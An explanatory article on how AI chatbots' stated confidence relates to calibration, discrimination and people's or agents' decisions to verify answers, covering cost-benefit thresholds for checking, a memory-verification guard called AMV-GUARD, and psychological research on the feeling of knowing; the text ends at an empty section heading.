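# How stated model confidence affects whether users and systems re-check answers

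## Confidence, verification and reliance

AI chatbots often indicate how likely their answers are to be right. Researchers study how accurate these indications are and what people do after seeing them, including whether they check the answer before using it. For example, a person might ask a chatbot how much of a prescribed antibiotic to take and be told 500 mg every eight hours, with "85% confident" written beneath. The person could take the tablet, ignore the reply, or compare it with the leaflet in the box. The dose could be wrong. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, made errors that included a dangerously high drug dose. Whether the person should check the leaflet after seeing the 85% depends on what the number measures, how accurate it is, and how the harm from a wrong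 dose compares with the inconvenience of a minute's reading.

### Forms of stated confidence

Stated confidence is any expression of how likely an answer is to be right. The plainest form is a percentage, but it can also be a label ("high confidence"), a coloured highlight on the doubtful words, or a hedge such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) shows several of these in a mock-up of a chat about a medicine's side effects. One version put 85% under a reply and 30% under the next. Others used the labels high and low, a tick or warning symbol that opened to show more detail, or a change of wording from "reliable sources agree" to "I can't confirm this information".

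An answer with no hedge or confidence score still expresses confidence. Most readers will assume that "Take 500 mg every eight hours" is stated without reservation. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) redefines hallucination, the usual word for a language model's false statements, as confident error, meaning incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification. On this definition, a wrong dose offered as a guess is not a hallucination, though it can still harm someone who takes it. The definition therefore treats the wording of an answer as an expression of confidence, just like a percentage.

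Displays also differ in how much of the answer each rating covers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed uncertainty as one bar for a whole response, as a figure on each supporting or opposing argument in a diagram, or as red shading on single words. A reply about a dose contains a drug name, an amount, an interval and perhaps a daily maximum, and a rating of 85% for the whole reply doesn't show which of these is uncertain. The study also displayed uncertainty instead of confidence, with a longer red bar for greater uncertainty, so 85% confidence would appear as 15%.

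A language model, the program that produces a chatbot's text, assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word it generates, and researchers can compute a confidence score from those probabilities. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) call this implicit confidence. Explicit confidence is what a model writes out in words or numbers when asked. Users see an implicit score, and it becomes stated confidence, only when an interface displays it, as the red shading did.

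### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy: a chatbot is well calibrated if the answers it gives at 80% are right 80% of the time. When confidence runs higher than accuracy the chatbot is overconfident, and when accuracy runs higher it is underconfident. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves are. (Psychologists also call it sensitivity or resolution.)

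The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) counts a tie as half. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

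A chatbot can do well on one property and badly on the other. Suppose three chatbots answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right and four wrong. They differ only in the confidence they display.

| Confidence displayed | On the six right answers | On the four wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | six at 60% | four at 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% or 99% | six at 99% | four at 90% | 0.366 | 1 |
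| 40% or 80% | four at 80%, two at 40% | one at 80%, three at 40% | 0 | 0.71 |

The chatbot that always shows 60% is perfectly calibrated, since six in ten of its answers are right, but its number is useless for picking out the wrong ones. Yona and colleagues use the same constant 60% to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. The chatbot that shows 99% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because its answers at 90% are never right. This pattern extends a two-answer example in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), where a wrong answer at 0.9 and a right one at 0.99 give perfect discrimination and severe overconfidence.

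The AUROC of 0.71 comes from pairing each right answer with each wrong one. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. For the chatbot that shows 40% or 80%, the right answer has the higher number in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher number in 2. Counting each tie as half gives 12 + 5 = 17, and 17 divided by 24 is about 0.71.

The calibration column uses a common measure called expected calibration error. The researcher sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

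ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

For the 90%-or-99% chatbot, this is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.366. Putting all ten answers in one group would give 0.354, so the result depends a little on how the researcher groups the answers. With real data, groups with only a few answers also make the estimate noisy.

Both properties matter to someone deciding what to check. Suppose a user has time to look up four of the ten answers and starts with those given the lowest confidence. With the 90%-or-99% chatbot, the user catches all four errors. With the 40%-or-80% chatbot, the user catches 2.4 on average, and with the constant 60%, the user has to pick at random and catches 1.6. Now suppose the user looks up every answer marked below 70%. With the constant 60%, the user checks all ten answers. With the 40%-or-80% chatbot, the user checks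 five and catches three of the four errors. With the 90%-or-99% chatbot, the user checks none and misses all four errors, even though this chatbot ranks its answers best. Discrimination is therefore enough for deciding which answers to check first, but using a fixed threshold also requires calibration.

In the antibiotic example, good calibration would mean that about 15 in every 100 answers marked 85% are wrong, but it would not tell the person whether this dose is one of them. A chatbot that is well calibrated across all its answers may also be poorly calibrated on doses, because underconfidence on geography could offset overconfidence on medicines.

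### Checking an answer and relying on it

Verification, or re-checking, means consulting evidence beyond an answer before using it, such as by opening a source, running a search, redoing a calculation or querying a record. Reliance means using an AI system's answer as one's own. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) follows earlier work in treating trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help one reach a goal under uncertainty, and reliance as the decision to use the system's output.

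Confidence in an answer, verification and reliance are distinct, but people often conflate them because they assume that anyone who trusts an answer will use it and anyone who doubts it will check it. A pharmacist who dismisses a chatbot's suggested dose of 500 mg because "chatbots always get doses wrong" has rejected the answer without checking it. A colleague who finds the same dose in a reference book and uses it has both checked the answer and relied on it. Pyae argues that checking can be routine for people who trust a chatbot, and objects to a long habit in automation research of treating trust and checking as opposite ends of one scale.

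Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, define overreliance as accepting an incorrect AI answer and underreliance as rejecting a correct one. Neither definition depends on whether the user checked the answer. A patient who reads the leaflet, misreads it and takes the chatbot's wrong dose has overrelied despite checking. A patient who takes the chatbot's dose without checking the leaflet has not overrelied if the dose happens to be correct.

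It is not always clear what counts as verification. A citation that nobody opens is not a check, even if it reassures the user. Asking the same chatbot "are you sure?" mostly produces more text from the same system, unless it runs a search. Consulting a second chatbot is harder to classify. Yazan and colleagues counted visits to other AI tools as fact-checking but kept them separate from visits to ordinary web pages. This seems sensible, because a second chatbot may have learned the same mistake.

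### How researchers measure checking

Direct measures record what a person did. Villavicencio and colleagues logged whether participants clicked the links in an AI response and whether they used a search panel beside it. Yazan and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that recorded the web addresses they opened while answering each question. They logged participants' messages to the chatbot separately.

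Other measures record agreement or trust instead. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI system's. Trust ratings come from questionnaires that ask how far people accept statements such as "I generally trust the chatbot's answers". Agreement is the standard measure in studies where an AI system gives advice and a person makes the final decision. This may be partly because, as Pyae notes, people in many of the older decision-support settings had no practical way to check the advice when deciding.

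Agreement rates don't measure whether anyone checked an answer. If 100 patients are shown a correct dose and take it without checking, and another 100 take it only after confirming it in the leaflet, agreement is 100% in both groups, though only the second group checked. If a "low confidence" label then leads 30 patients in the first group to refuse the dose, agreement in that group falls to 70%. A study that measured only agreement might report that the label made these patients more careful, even though none of them read the leaflet.

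Accuracy has a similar weakness as a measure of checking. Villavicencio and colleagues asked questions with two possible answers, so a participant who rejected a wrong AI answer was automatically right, whether or not they had searched. With more options, rejecting a wrong answer no longer guarantees a correct one, but participants can still reach the correct answer through prior knowledge or a guess.

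The direct measures also have gaps. The extension that Yazan and colleagues built recorded which tab was active but not what happened inside it, so it could not show whether participants read the pages they opened. Participants could also delete addresses from the record, and logs miss offline sources such as a printed leaflet. Asking people whether they checked can cover offline sources, but Yazan and colleagues avoided asking after every question because it tires participants and because some may not disclose what they used. Responses to a general statement like the one in Pyae's survey, "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it", reflect how people see their own habits and cannot be tied to any particular answer.

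### Agents, generated answers and stored answers

Agents, which are language models that take actions with tools over several steps, can also check answers. Their tools can include a memory, a computer interface and a web browser, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that agents work "with little to no human oversight". An agent that reorders a patient's tablets may therefore be the only party able to look up the dose first.

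Agents and chatbots use both generated answers, which the model produces in response to the question, and stored answers, which the system saved earlier and reads back. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, for example, ChatGPT keeps saved memories apart from the chat history, so deleting a conversation does not automatically delete a memory made from it. In some cases a "Sources" panel lets the user open the past chat or file behind a personalised reply. A generated answer can also rely on a stored one, as when a new sentence about a dose draws on a memory from months ago.

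Checking a generated answer usually means consulting a leaflet or a search engine. A stored answer can most obviously be checked against the record it came from, and there is often good reason to do so, because saving can remove expressions of doubt. *FACTWASH* (2026) lists what a memory can lose when a model writes it from a conversation, including a hedge, a condition, a date and the name of whoever made the claim. A patient might say in March, "I think the doctor said 500 mg, at least until the blood test." The stored memory might read "User takes 500 mg," which sounds certain only because of the rewriting.

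*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents keep track of evidence, recommends storing each memory with its source, the time it was written, the supporting evidence, a confidence value and a history of updates. Without these details, a user or system that re-checks the memory later can examine only its wording. The confidence value also needs a date, because a value of 85% recorded in March is a judgement of the evidence available at that time.

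Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, calls the original document the source record and the pointer from the memory back to it the provenance link. A memory is stale when a newer record has withdrawn what the memory states, though its link still leads to the source record. An agent may hold more memories than it can check before it must act, and the number of checks it can make is its verification budget.

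For such an agent, requesting a record is the equivalent of a person clicking a link. In Nakayashiki's set-up, the agent names the memories it wants to check, and the archive returns the original record for each, along with any newer record that has replaced it. Every check goes through the archive, so the log is more complete than a browser history, which misses anything a person checks offline. A request does not prove that the agent used the returned records, so Nakayashiki scores the agent's final decision separately from its requests.

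## When a check is worth its cost

A person deciding whether to look something up can weigh the harm a wrong answer would do against the time, money or effort of checking. Let q be the probability that the answer is right, L the loss from using a wrong one, and c the cost of a check. Suppose for now that the check is perfect, so it always shows whether the answer is right and supplies the correct one if it isn't. Someone who skips the check faces an expected loss of (1 − q)L. Someone who checks pays c and loses nothing more. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when

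(1 − q)L > c, or equivalently q < 1 − c/L.

If the "85% confident" on the antibiotic dose is well calibrated, 1 − q is 0.15. Spending a minute reading the leaflet is then worthwhile if a wrong dose would be more than about 6.7 times as bad as losing that minute, which is true of almost any medicine. The same 85% on an answer to an idle question about a film might not justify the minute. Short of certainty, confidence alone can't determine whether to check, because even at 99% a check is worthwhile if an error would be more than 100 times as bad as the time lost checking.

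In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model gives them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. A quarter said they decide whether to check based on the likely consequences of a mistake. These figures are self-reported and may not match what people actually did.

### A thousand answers

Suppose a user has 1,000 answers, each uncaught error costs 20 and each check costs 1. A check is worth its cost when the answer's chance of being right is below 1 − 1/20, or 95%. 600 of the answers are in a group that is right 98% of the time, and 400 are in a group that is right 70% of the time, so 12 + 120 = 132 are wrong. The user can tell the groups apart only by their confidence labels, and checks every answer labelled below 95%.

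| Labels on the 98% and 70% groups | Answers checked | Errors missed | Total cost | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 70% (calibrated) | 400 | 12 | 400 + 240 = 640 | 0.79 |
| 98% and 96% | 0 | 132 | 0 + 2,640 = 2,640 | 0.79 |
| 90% and 70% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 | 0.79 |
| 86.8% on every answer | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 | 0.5 |

When the 70% group is labeled 96%, the user checks nothing and loses four times as much as with calibrated labels. Discrimination is no worse, since the better group still has the higher number, so the extra loss comes entirely from miscalibration.

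Underconfidence does less damage here. If the 98% group is labelled 90%, the user checks everything, which costs 360 more than using calibrated labels, whereas the overconfident labels cost 2,000 more. Each needless check on a 98% answer wastes 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, but each skipped check on a 70% answer loses 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5. A needless check wastes at most the cost of checking, while skipping a check can lose nearly the full cost of the error.

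Miscalibration adds no cost if it doesn't move the stated confidence across the threshold for checking. If the 70% group were labelled 90%, the user would still check those 400 answers and still pay 640, although the expected calibration error would be 0.08. Labelling the 98% group as 90% gives a smaller calibration error, 0.048, but the user pays more because they now check those answers too. Average calibration error is a poor guide to what bad labels will cost a particular user.

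A label of 86.8% on every answer, which is the overall accuracy, is calibrated but uninformative, like the constant 60% in the earlier example. The best policy is then to check everything at a cost of 1,000, as it would be for someone who had no labels and knew only the average. The calibrated labels of 98% and 70% save 360 by separating the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones. Labels that identified exactly which answers were wrong would save far more, since the user would make only 132 checks.

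Past results can be used to correct miscalibrated labels if answers with higher stated confidence are right more often. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, asked a language model how confident it was on factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. They then fitted a never-decreasing curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy and used it to convert new confidence values. Expected calibration error fell from 0.618 to 0.029. A conversion like this could turn the misleading 96% back into 70%, but it could not tell answers apart if they were all labelled 86.8%, because it would give them all the same new value.

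### Checks that can be wrong

Real checks are less dependable than the one in this example. A leaflet may be out of date, and a search may bring up the wrong page. In the question-answering task that Ding and colleagues set, a right answer earns a reward of 1, and retrieving a document first multiplies the reward by a discount γ (gamma). The agent should retrieve when

γ × (accuracy after retrieval) ≥ accuracy without retrieval.

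If γ is 0.95 and retrieval always leads to the right answer, the agent should retrieve whenever its confidence is at or below 95%, the same threshold as before. If the agent is right only 80% of the time after retrieving, the threshold drops to 76%, so an agent that is 85% sure should answer directly.

Checkers also raise false alarms, which matter most when errors are rare. Suppose a tool flags 90% of wrong answers but also 10% of right ones. Among the 400 answers that are right 70% of the time, it would raise about 136 flags, and 108 would be correct. Among the 600 that are right 98% of the time, it would raise about 70 flags, and only 11 would be correct. *HALLMARK* (2026), an evaluation of citation-checking tools, similarly concludes that language models are worth using as checkers where false citations are common, or where a person later filters out the false alarms. They cost cents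 per citation, while simpler rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent.

Doctors have long faced the same problem with diagnostic tests. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review an approach that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for deciding whether to treat, test or do neither. Let H be the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have the disease, and B the benefit of treating one who does. The test's sensitivity, Se, is the share of diseased patients it detects, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of healthy patients it clears. The test is useful only if the probability of disease lies between two values:

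lower limit = (1 − Sp)H ÷ [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B]

upper limit = Sp × H ÷ [Sp × H + (1 − Se)B]

Below the lower limit, the disease would be too unlikely to treat even after a positive result, and above the upper limit it would be likely enough to treat even after a negative one. These limits don't account for the test's expense or invasiveness, either of which narrows the range over which it is worth doing.

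The range of probabilities in which a check is worthwhile depends on the stakes. de Rooij and colleagues estimated this range for hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, based on clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases. For a stable patient, a rapid genetic test was worth doing when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient with possible disease outside the brain, the range was 0.08% to 23%. A doctor who puts the probability at 30% should therefore test the stable patient but treat the unstable one without waiting for a result.

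### The value of information

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, gave a general account of what a check is worth in *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984). Claude Shannon's theory of communication had measured information by probabilities alone. Howard pointed out that, by this measure, news of losing everything on the stock market and news of whale steak for supper contain the same information if they are equally probable. He proposed valuing information by how much better a decision-maker could expect to do by having it before choosing.

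Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. The company's best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal one of the unknowns. Learning its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by only 1/96, while learning the rivals' bid would raise it by 27/96. The rivals' bid is only twice as uncertain, but knowing it lets the company control whether it wins the contract, while knowing its own cost only lets it adjust its price.

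No real investigation can be worth more than the clairvoyant's information, so the company should pay even the most thorough cost accountant less than 1/96. Howard also found that learning both facts was worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Valuing each check separately can therefore understate what the two are worth together.

A check is worth nothing if no possible result would change the decision, even if it removes a great deal of uncertainty. Language models often buy such checks anyway. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gave seven models simulated tasks with unreliable partners, whose work the models could pay to test. In 32 of the 74 scenarios built around this choice, the best policy was to buy no test. The models bought 108 tests in those scenarios, and 61 of them would have had no value even if free. In another case, six of the seven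 models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later expected losses by only 0.046.

### Proceed, verify or decline

A user can also reject an answer without checking it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) analyses the choice between accepting an answer, rejecting it and checking it thoroughly. If q is the probability that the answer is right, accepting has an expected cost of (1 − q)L and rejecting has an expected cost of qK, where L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer and K is the loss from discarding a right one. Checking costs c. With L = 20, c = 1 and K = 10, the user minimises expected cost by rejecting answers below 10% confidence, accepting those above 95% and checking the rest.

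Kiyani and colleagues prove that a two-threshold rule of this kind is optimal when confidence is calibrated. They also show that users save the most checks when confidence is often close to 0 or 1, a property they call sharpness.

In that analysis, the costs stay fixed while confidence varies. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps confidence fixed and varies the costs, for agents that act on remembered facts. In its example, the user supplied a shipping address sixty days ago, nothing contradicts it, and its recorded confidence is 0.72. The agent should send routine printed documents there without checking, but re-confirm the address before sending a valuable item. No score based on the memory alone can produce both decisions, since the memory is identical in the two cases.

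Suppose the 0.72 is well calibrated, so the address has a 28% chance of being wrong, and suppose a check costs 1 and declining to send the parcel costs 5. The check shows whether the stored address is right but doesn't supply a new one, so an agent that finds a mistake must either decline or send the parcel anyway. The table gives the expected cost of each policy with a perfect check and with a check that is right 90% of the time.

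| Cost of a wrong address | Proceed | Decline | Perfect check first | 90% reliable check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 5 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 50 | 14 | 5 | 2.40 | 4.02 |
| 200 | 56 | 5 | 2.40 | 6 |

When an error costs 3, the agent should proceed without checking. Declining costs 5, so sending the documents would be better even if a perfect check showed that the address was wrong. The check would add a cost of 1 without changing the decision.

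When an error costs 200, proceeding has an expected cost of 0.28 × 200 = 56. With a perfect check that costs 1, the agent sends the item if the address is right and declines in the other 28% of cases, for an expected total of 1 + 0.28 × 5 = 2.40. The agent should therefore check, however valuable the item is. In general, a perfect check stays worthwhile however high the stakes if it costs less than the probability that the memory is right times the cost of declining, which here is 0.72 × 5 = 3.6.

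The 90% reliable check is useful when an error costs 50 but not when it costs 200. A confirming result lowers the chance that the address is wrong from 28% to 0.028 ÷ 0.676, or about 4.1%. If an error costs 200, the expected loss is then about 8.3, which is still worse than declining. Since the agent would decline after either result, it should skip the check and decline immediately. With these numbers, the agent should proceed when an error costs less than about 10.4, verify when it costs between about 10.4 and 85, and decline when it costs more than 85.

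Wang and colleagues prove that this sequence holds in general for an imperfect check, though the middle stage disappears if the check's cost is too high. A check can therefore become worthwhile as the stakes rise, then pointless as they rise further.

According to the same paper, a check is valuable only because the agent can do something else after a bad result. A tempting mistake is to value a check by how much it reduces the risk of an action the agent has already settled on. Suppose the agent will send the valuable item regardless, with an expected loss of 56. A perfect check would reveal a loss of 0 with probability 0.72 or a loss of 200 with probability 0.28, which still averages 56. An agent that valued checks this way would never make one that cost anything.

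### AMV-GUARD in simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-GUARD, a program that examines an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. It identifies the facts an action depends on and estimates the probability that each supporting memory is wrong, using details such as its age, its source and any conflicting records. It then combines these probabilities with how much harm an error would do to calculate the value of every available check. It runs the most valuable check, updates its estimates and recalculates until no remaining check is worth running, then allows the action or declines it. If a check refutes a fact that the action needs, the agent can propose a different action.

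When no single check is worthwhile, AMV-GUARD searches for two checks that are worthwhile together. This addresses the problem Howard found with valuing facts separately. On development data, adding this step raised the share of safe actions that went ahead from 17.0% to 100%, and the average cost of checks rose from 0.059 to 1.213.

The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which agents send messages and change phone settings. The researchers altered some facts after the agent had stored them, and made some checks noisy or unavailable. They compared AMV-GUARD with a policy that always proceeds, one that always verifies, and a static version that has the same information but doesn't reconsider its choice of checks as results come in.

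| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an action proceeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.23% |
| Always verify | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% | 74.58% |
| Static | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% | 72.34% |
| AMV-GUARD | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% | 73.91% |

AMV-GUARD spent 33.9% less on checks than the static version and 38.3% less than the always-verify policy. A program that declined every action would also score zero for harm and cost, so the share of cases in which an action proceeded matters too. AMV-GUARD allowed an action in 44.17% of cases and declined in 24.00%. In the remaining 31.83%, the agent finished without needing an approved action, for example because the task was already done.

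The always-verify policy let more actions proceed, but many of them were harmful. It also lacked AMV-GUARD's final test of whether the remaining risk was acceptable, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking everything rather than checking selectively. The static version had that test, so the 33.9% saving is better evidence for choosing checks one at a time.

The saving held up better in other settings than the other results did. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's language model, AMV-GUARD reduced the cost of checks by 58.9% compared with the static version, but it let actions proceed in fewer cases and completed fewer tasks (70.16% against 74.79%). In AppWorld, another simulated environment, a simplified version reduced the cost of checks by 21.3%, but it let harmful actions through in 7.89% of cases and completed slightly fewer tasks than the static version.

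A separate experiment varied only the size of the loss, keeping the action and the memories the same. AMV-GUARD verified in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. At high loss it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through in 64.2% of cases. At medium loss both versions let them through in 64.2% of cases, so considering the stakes improved safety only when they were high.

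All of this depends on good estimates of how likely each memory is to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues gave AMV-GUARD the raw confidence values instead of calibrated estimates, it made no checks and let harmful actions through in 65.83% of cases, almost as often as the policy that always proceeds.

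## Feeling of knowing and the decision to search, recompute or look up

People usually decide whether to look something up by how sure they feel, rather than by working out a probability, and they can feel sure before they have an answer. Someone who can't remember the capital of Australia may still be certain they would pick it out of a list. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, a person's judgement that they have an answer in memory and would recognise it, though they can't recall it now.

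The feeling of knowing affects whether people keep trying to remember an answer, work it out, or look it up. Most experiments on these choices involve people searching their memories for words, names and sums.

### Hart's recall-judge-recognise method

The standard test of the feeling of knowing comes from *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965). Participants first try to answer general-knowledge questions from memory. For each question they can't answer, they judge whether they would recognise the answer if they saw it. They then take a multiple-choice test on those questions, and the researcher compares their judgements with the results. In Hart's two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, participants could predict fairly well which answers they would recognise.

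Nelson and Narens (1990) recall in *Metamemory* that this finding seemed paradoxical when they began their research in the mid-1970s, because people appeared to be judging the contents of memories they couldn't reach.

Koriat (1993), in *How do we know that we know?*, says that feeling-of-knowing judgements usually predict better than chance but far from perfectly. In *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) asked students 64 questions and had them rate from 1 to 10 how likely they were to recognise each answer. When the students couldn't recall an answer, they picked it out of four options 33.7% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The AUROC of their ratings was 0.55, only slightly better than chance.

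Nelson and Narens got even worse results at first. In their early experiments, participants saw each number-word pair once, then compared the pairs by how likely they were to recognise the words. Their judgements hardly changed when they repeated the task, but were almost unrelated to which words they later recognised.

The researchers came to suspect that the participants hadn't learned the pairs well enough to have anything to judge. In a later experiment, one group saw each pair once and took the test immediately. Another group studied until they had recalled every pair once, and took the test three weeks later. The feeling of knowing went with better recognition for 63% of the people who saw each pair once, which isn't reliably more than half, and for 86% of those who had learned the pairs. Better recall at the test doesn't explain the higher figure, because the group that had learned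 the pairs recalled only 25% of them, against 35% for the other group. But the groups differed in both how long they waited and how well they had learned the pairs, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered.

### Starting a search and accepting an answer

Nelson and Narens divide the management of memory into monitoring, which is judging one's own knowledge, and control, which is using that judgement to decide what to do next. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it.

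In their account, a person who reads a question first judges very quickly whether they are likely to know the answer. Contestants on quiz shows such as *Jeopardy!* may do something similar when they press the buzzer before the answer has come to mind. If the feeling of knowing is weak, the person can say "I don't know" straight away. People give such answers faster than they could search their memories, so they can't be waiting for a search to fail.

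If the feeling of knowing is strong enough, the person starts to search. Nelson and Narens assume that the search runs automatically and that people steer it by choosing cues, for example by going through the alphabet for the first letter. When a possible answer comes to mind, the person judges their confidence in it and gives the answer if that confidence is above some threshold. Otherwise they can keep searching. When nothing comes to mind, they consider whether they still feel they know the answer and whether it is worth more time, and give up if not. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) turn this account into algorithms for language models but do not test them.

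The confidence a person needs before giving an answer can change. Someone who searches for a while and finds nothing better may settle for an answer they held back earlier. Marijuana and high altitude also seem to change how much confidence people need. According to Nelson and Narens, people who had taken marijuana gave more wrong answers but were just as likely to recall the right ones, while people at high altitude on Mount Everest gave fewer wrong answers, also with no change in correct recall. We would expect this if marijuana and altitude changed how sure people had to be before answering but didn't affect their memory.

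Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) found that when people raise their threshold and withhold doubtful answers, a larger share of what they report is correct, but they generally report less of what they know. Their gain in accuracy depends on the strength of their incentive to be accurate and how well they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A chatbot user who discards every low-confidence answer without checking it makes a similar trade-off.

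Poor monitoring also leads to poor control. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students studied each item until they were sure they would get everything right on a recall test, but they then got 49% right. They had no time limit, so they had stopped studying because they thought they knew the material.

### Where the feeling comes from

In *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge*, Koriat (1995) argues that people infer what they know from cues other than the stored answer itself. He rejects the simplest explanation of the feeling of knowing, which he calls the trace-access view, that people can detect whether an answer is in memory before they retrieve it.

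One such cue is how familiar the question seems. A person who has heard a lot about Australia may feel that they know its capital even if they never learned it. Schwartz and Metcalfe tested this idea in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* by giving participants a cue word and asking them to recall the word it had been paired with. Participants had already seen half of the cue words while rating how pleasant various words were. This earlier exposure didn't help them recall the partner words, but it made them feel more likely to recognise them. Having participants produce some of the partner words themselves, instead of reading them, improved recall but didn't affect the feeling of knowing.

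Another possible cue is how much comes to mind during the search. Someone who can't recall the name of Australia's capital may remember that the name begins with C or that the city is inland. Koriat argued that the feeling of knowing is a by-product of trying to retrieve the answer, and grows with the amount of information that comes to mind. In his experiments with general-knowledge questions and nonsense strings of letters, people who reported more fragments of an answer felt surer they would recognise it, whether or not the fragments were right.

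Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, proposed that familiarity affects the feeling of knowing early, and that partial information affects it later, and only if the question seemed familiar enough to set off a search. If they are right, the split-second decision to start searching depends mostly on familiarity, and the decision to continue also depends on what the search has found.

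### Choosing between memory and calculation

*What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (Reder and Ritter, 1992) tested this split-second judgement with arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27. Few people know these answers by heart, so the researchers could control how much practice each participant had with a problem. Over two experiments, participants saw some problems many times and gradually learned the answers.

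In the procedure described in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997), participants had 850 milliseconds after a problem appeared to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. Reder and Ritter set this limit to make participants choose before they could retrieve the answer. Participants who chose to retrieve then had 1.4 seconds to start answering, and those who chose to calculate had 20 seconds. Correct, on-time retrievals earned by far the best reward.

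Participants could usually retrieve the answer when they chose to, and usually couldn't when they chose to calculate. But Reder and Ritter also switched the operation in some of the familiar problems, so that a participant who had practised multiplying two numbers now had to add them, or the reverse. Participants hadn't learned the answers to these problems, yet they were just as likely to think they knew them as they were with the original problems.

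The researchers varied how often participants saw whole problems and how often they saw the separate parts. Exposure to the parts was a better predictor of the feeling of knowing than knowledge of the answer was. Familiarity is normally a good guide, since people tend to recognise questions they have answered before, but it misleads them when they recognise the numbers or words in a question and have never learned the answer.

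Schunn and colleagues saw a gap in this evidence. A participant might mistake a switched problem for the original, start to recall the original's answer, and take that as a sign of knowing. The choice would then depend on starting to recall an answer, even though it was the wrong one.

To rule this out, they ran an experiment in which 25 students became familiar with some problems but got little practice answering them. Half the problems used multiplication and half used an invented operation, written #. To work out 52 # 34, participants added the first digits to get 8, added the second digits to get 6, multiplied 8 × 6 × 3 to get 144, and kept the last two digits, 44. A quarter of the trials used problems that participants rarely got to answer, because in five of every seven appearances the screen went blank as soon as they chose whether to retrieve or calculate.

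Schunn and colleagues found that whether people chose retrieval depended on how familiar the problem was. If people had been relying on a glimpse of some answer, they should have avoided retrieval for these problems. In a second experiment, familiarity had the same effect even when participants had become familiar with the problems 24 hours earlier.

Schunn and colleagues gave 50 points for a correct, on-time retrieval and 5 for a correct, on-time calculation, which makes it hard to tell how strong the feeling of knowing was. A participant who was sure of calculating correctly would score more on average by trying memory whenever the chance of success was above about 10%, because 0.1 × 50 = 5. Participants who chose retrieval may therefore have been sure they knew the answer or only thought they might. The same scoring applied to familiar and unfamiliar problems, so it doesn't explain why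 people chose retrieval more often as problems became familiar.

A false feeling of knowing often does little harm, since the person searches their memory, finds nothing and then has to calculate. It is more dangerous if the search produces a wrong answer. Nelson and Narens give the example of people who think of Sydney when they try to name the capital of Australia. A nurse who has worked out many doses of the same drug could likewise recall the dose for a patient of a different weight and skip the calculation that would have exposed the mistake.

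### Partial knowledge and familiar surroundings
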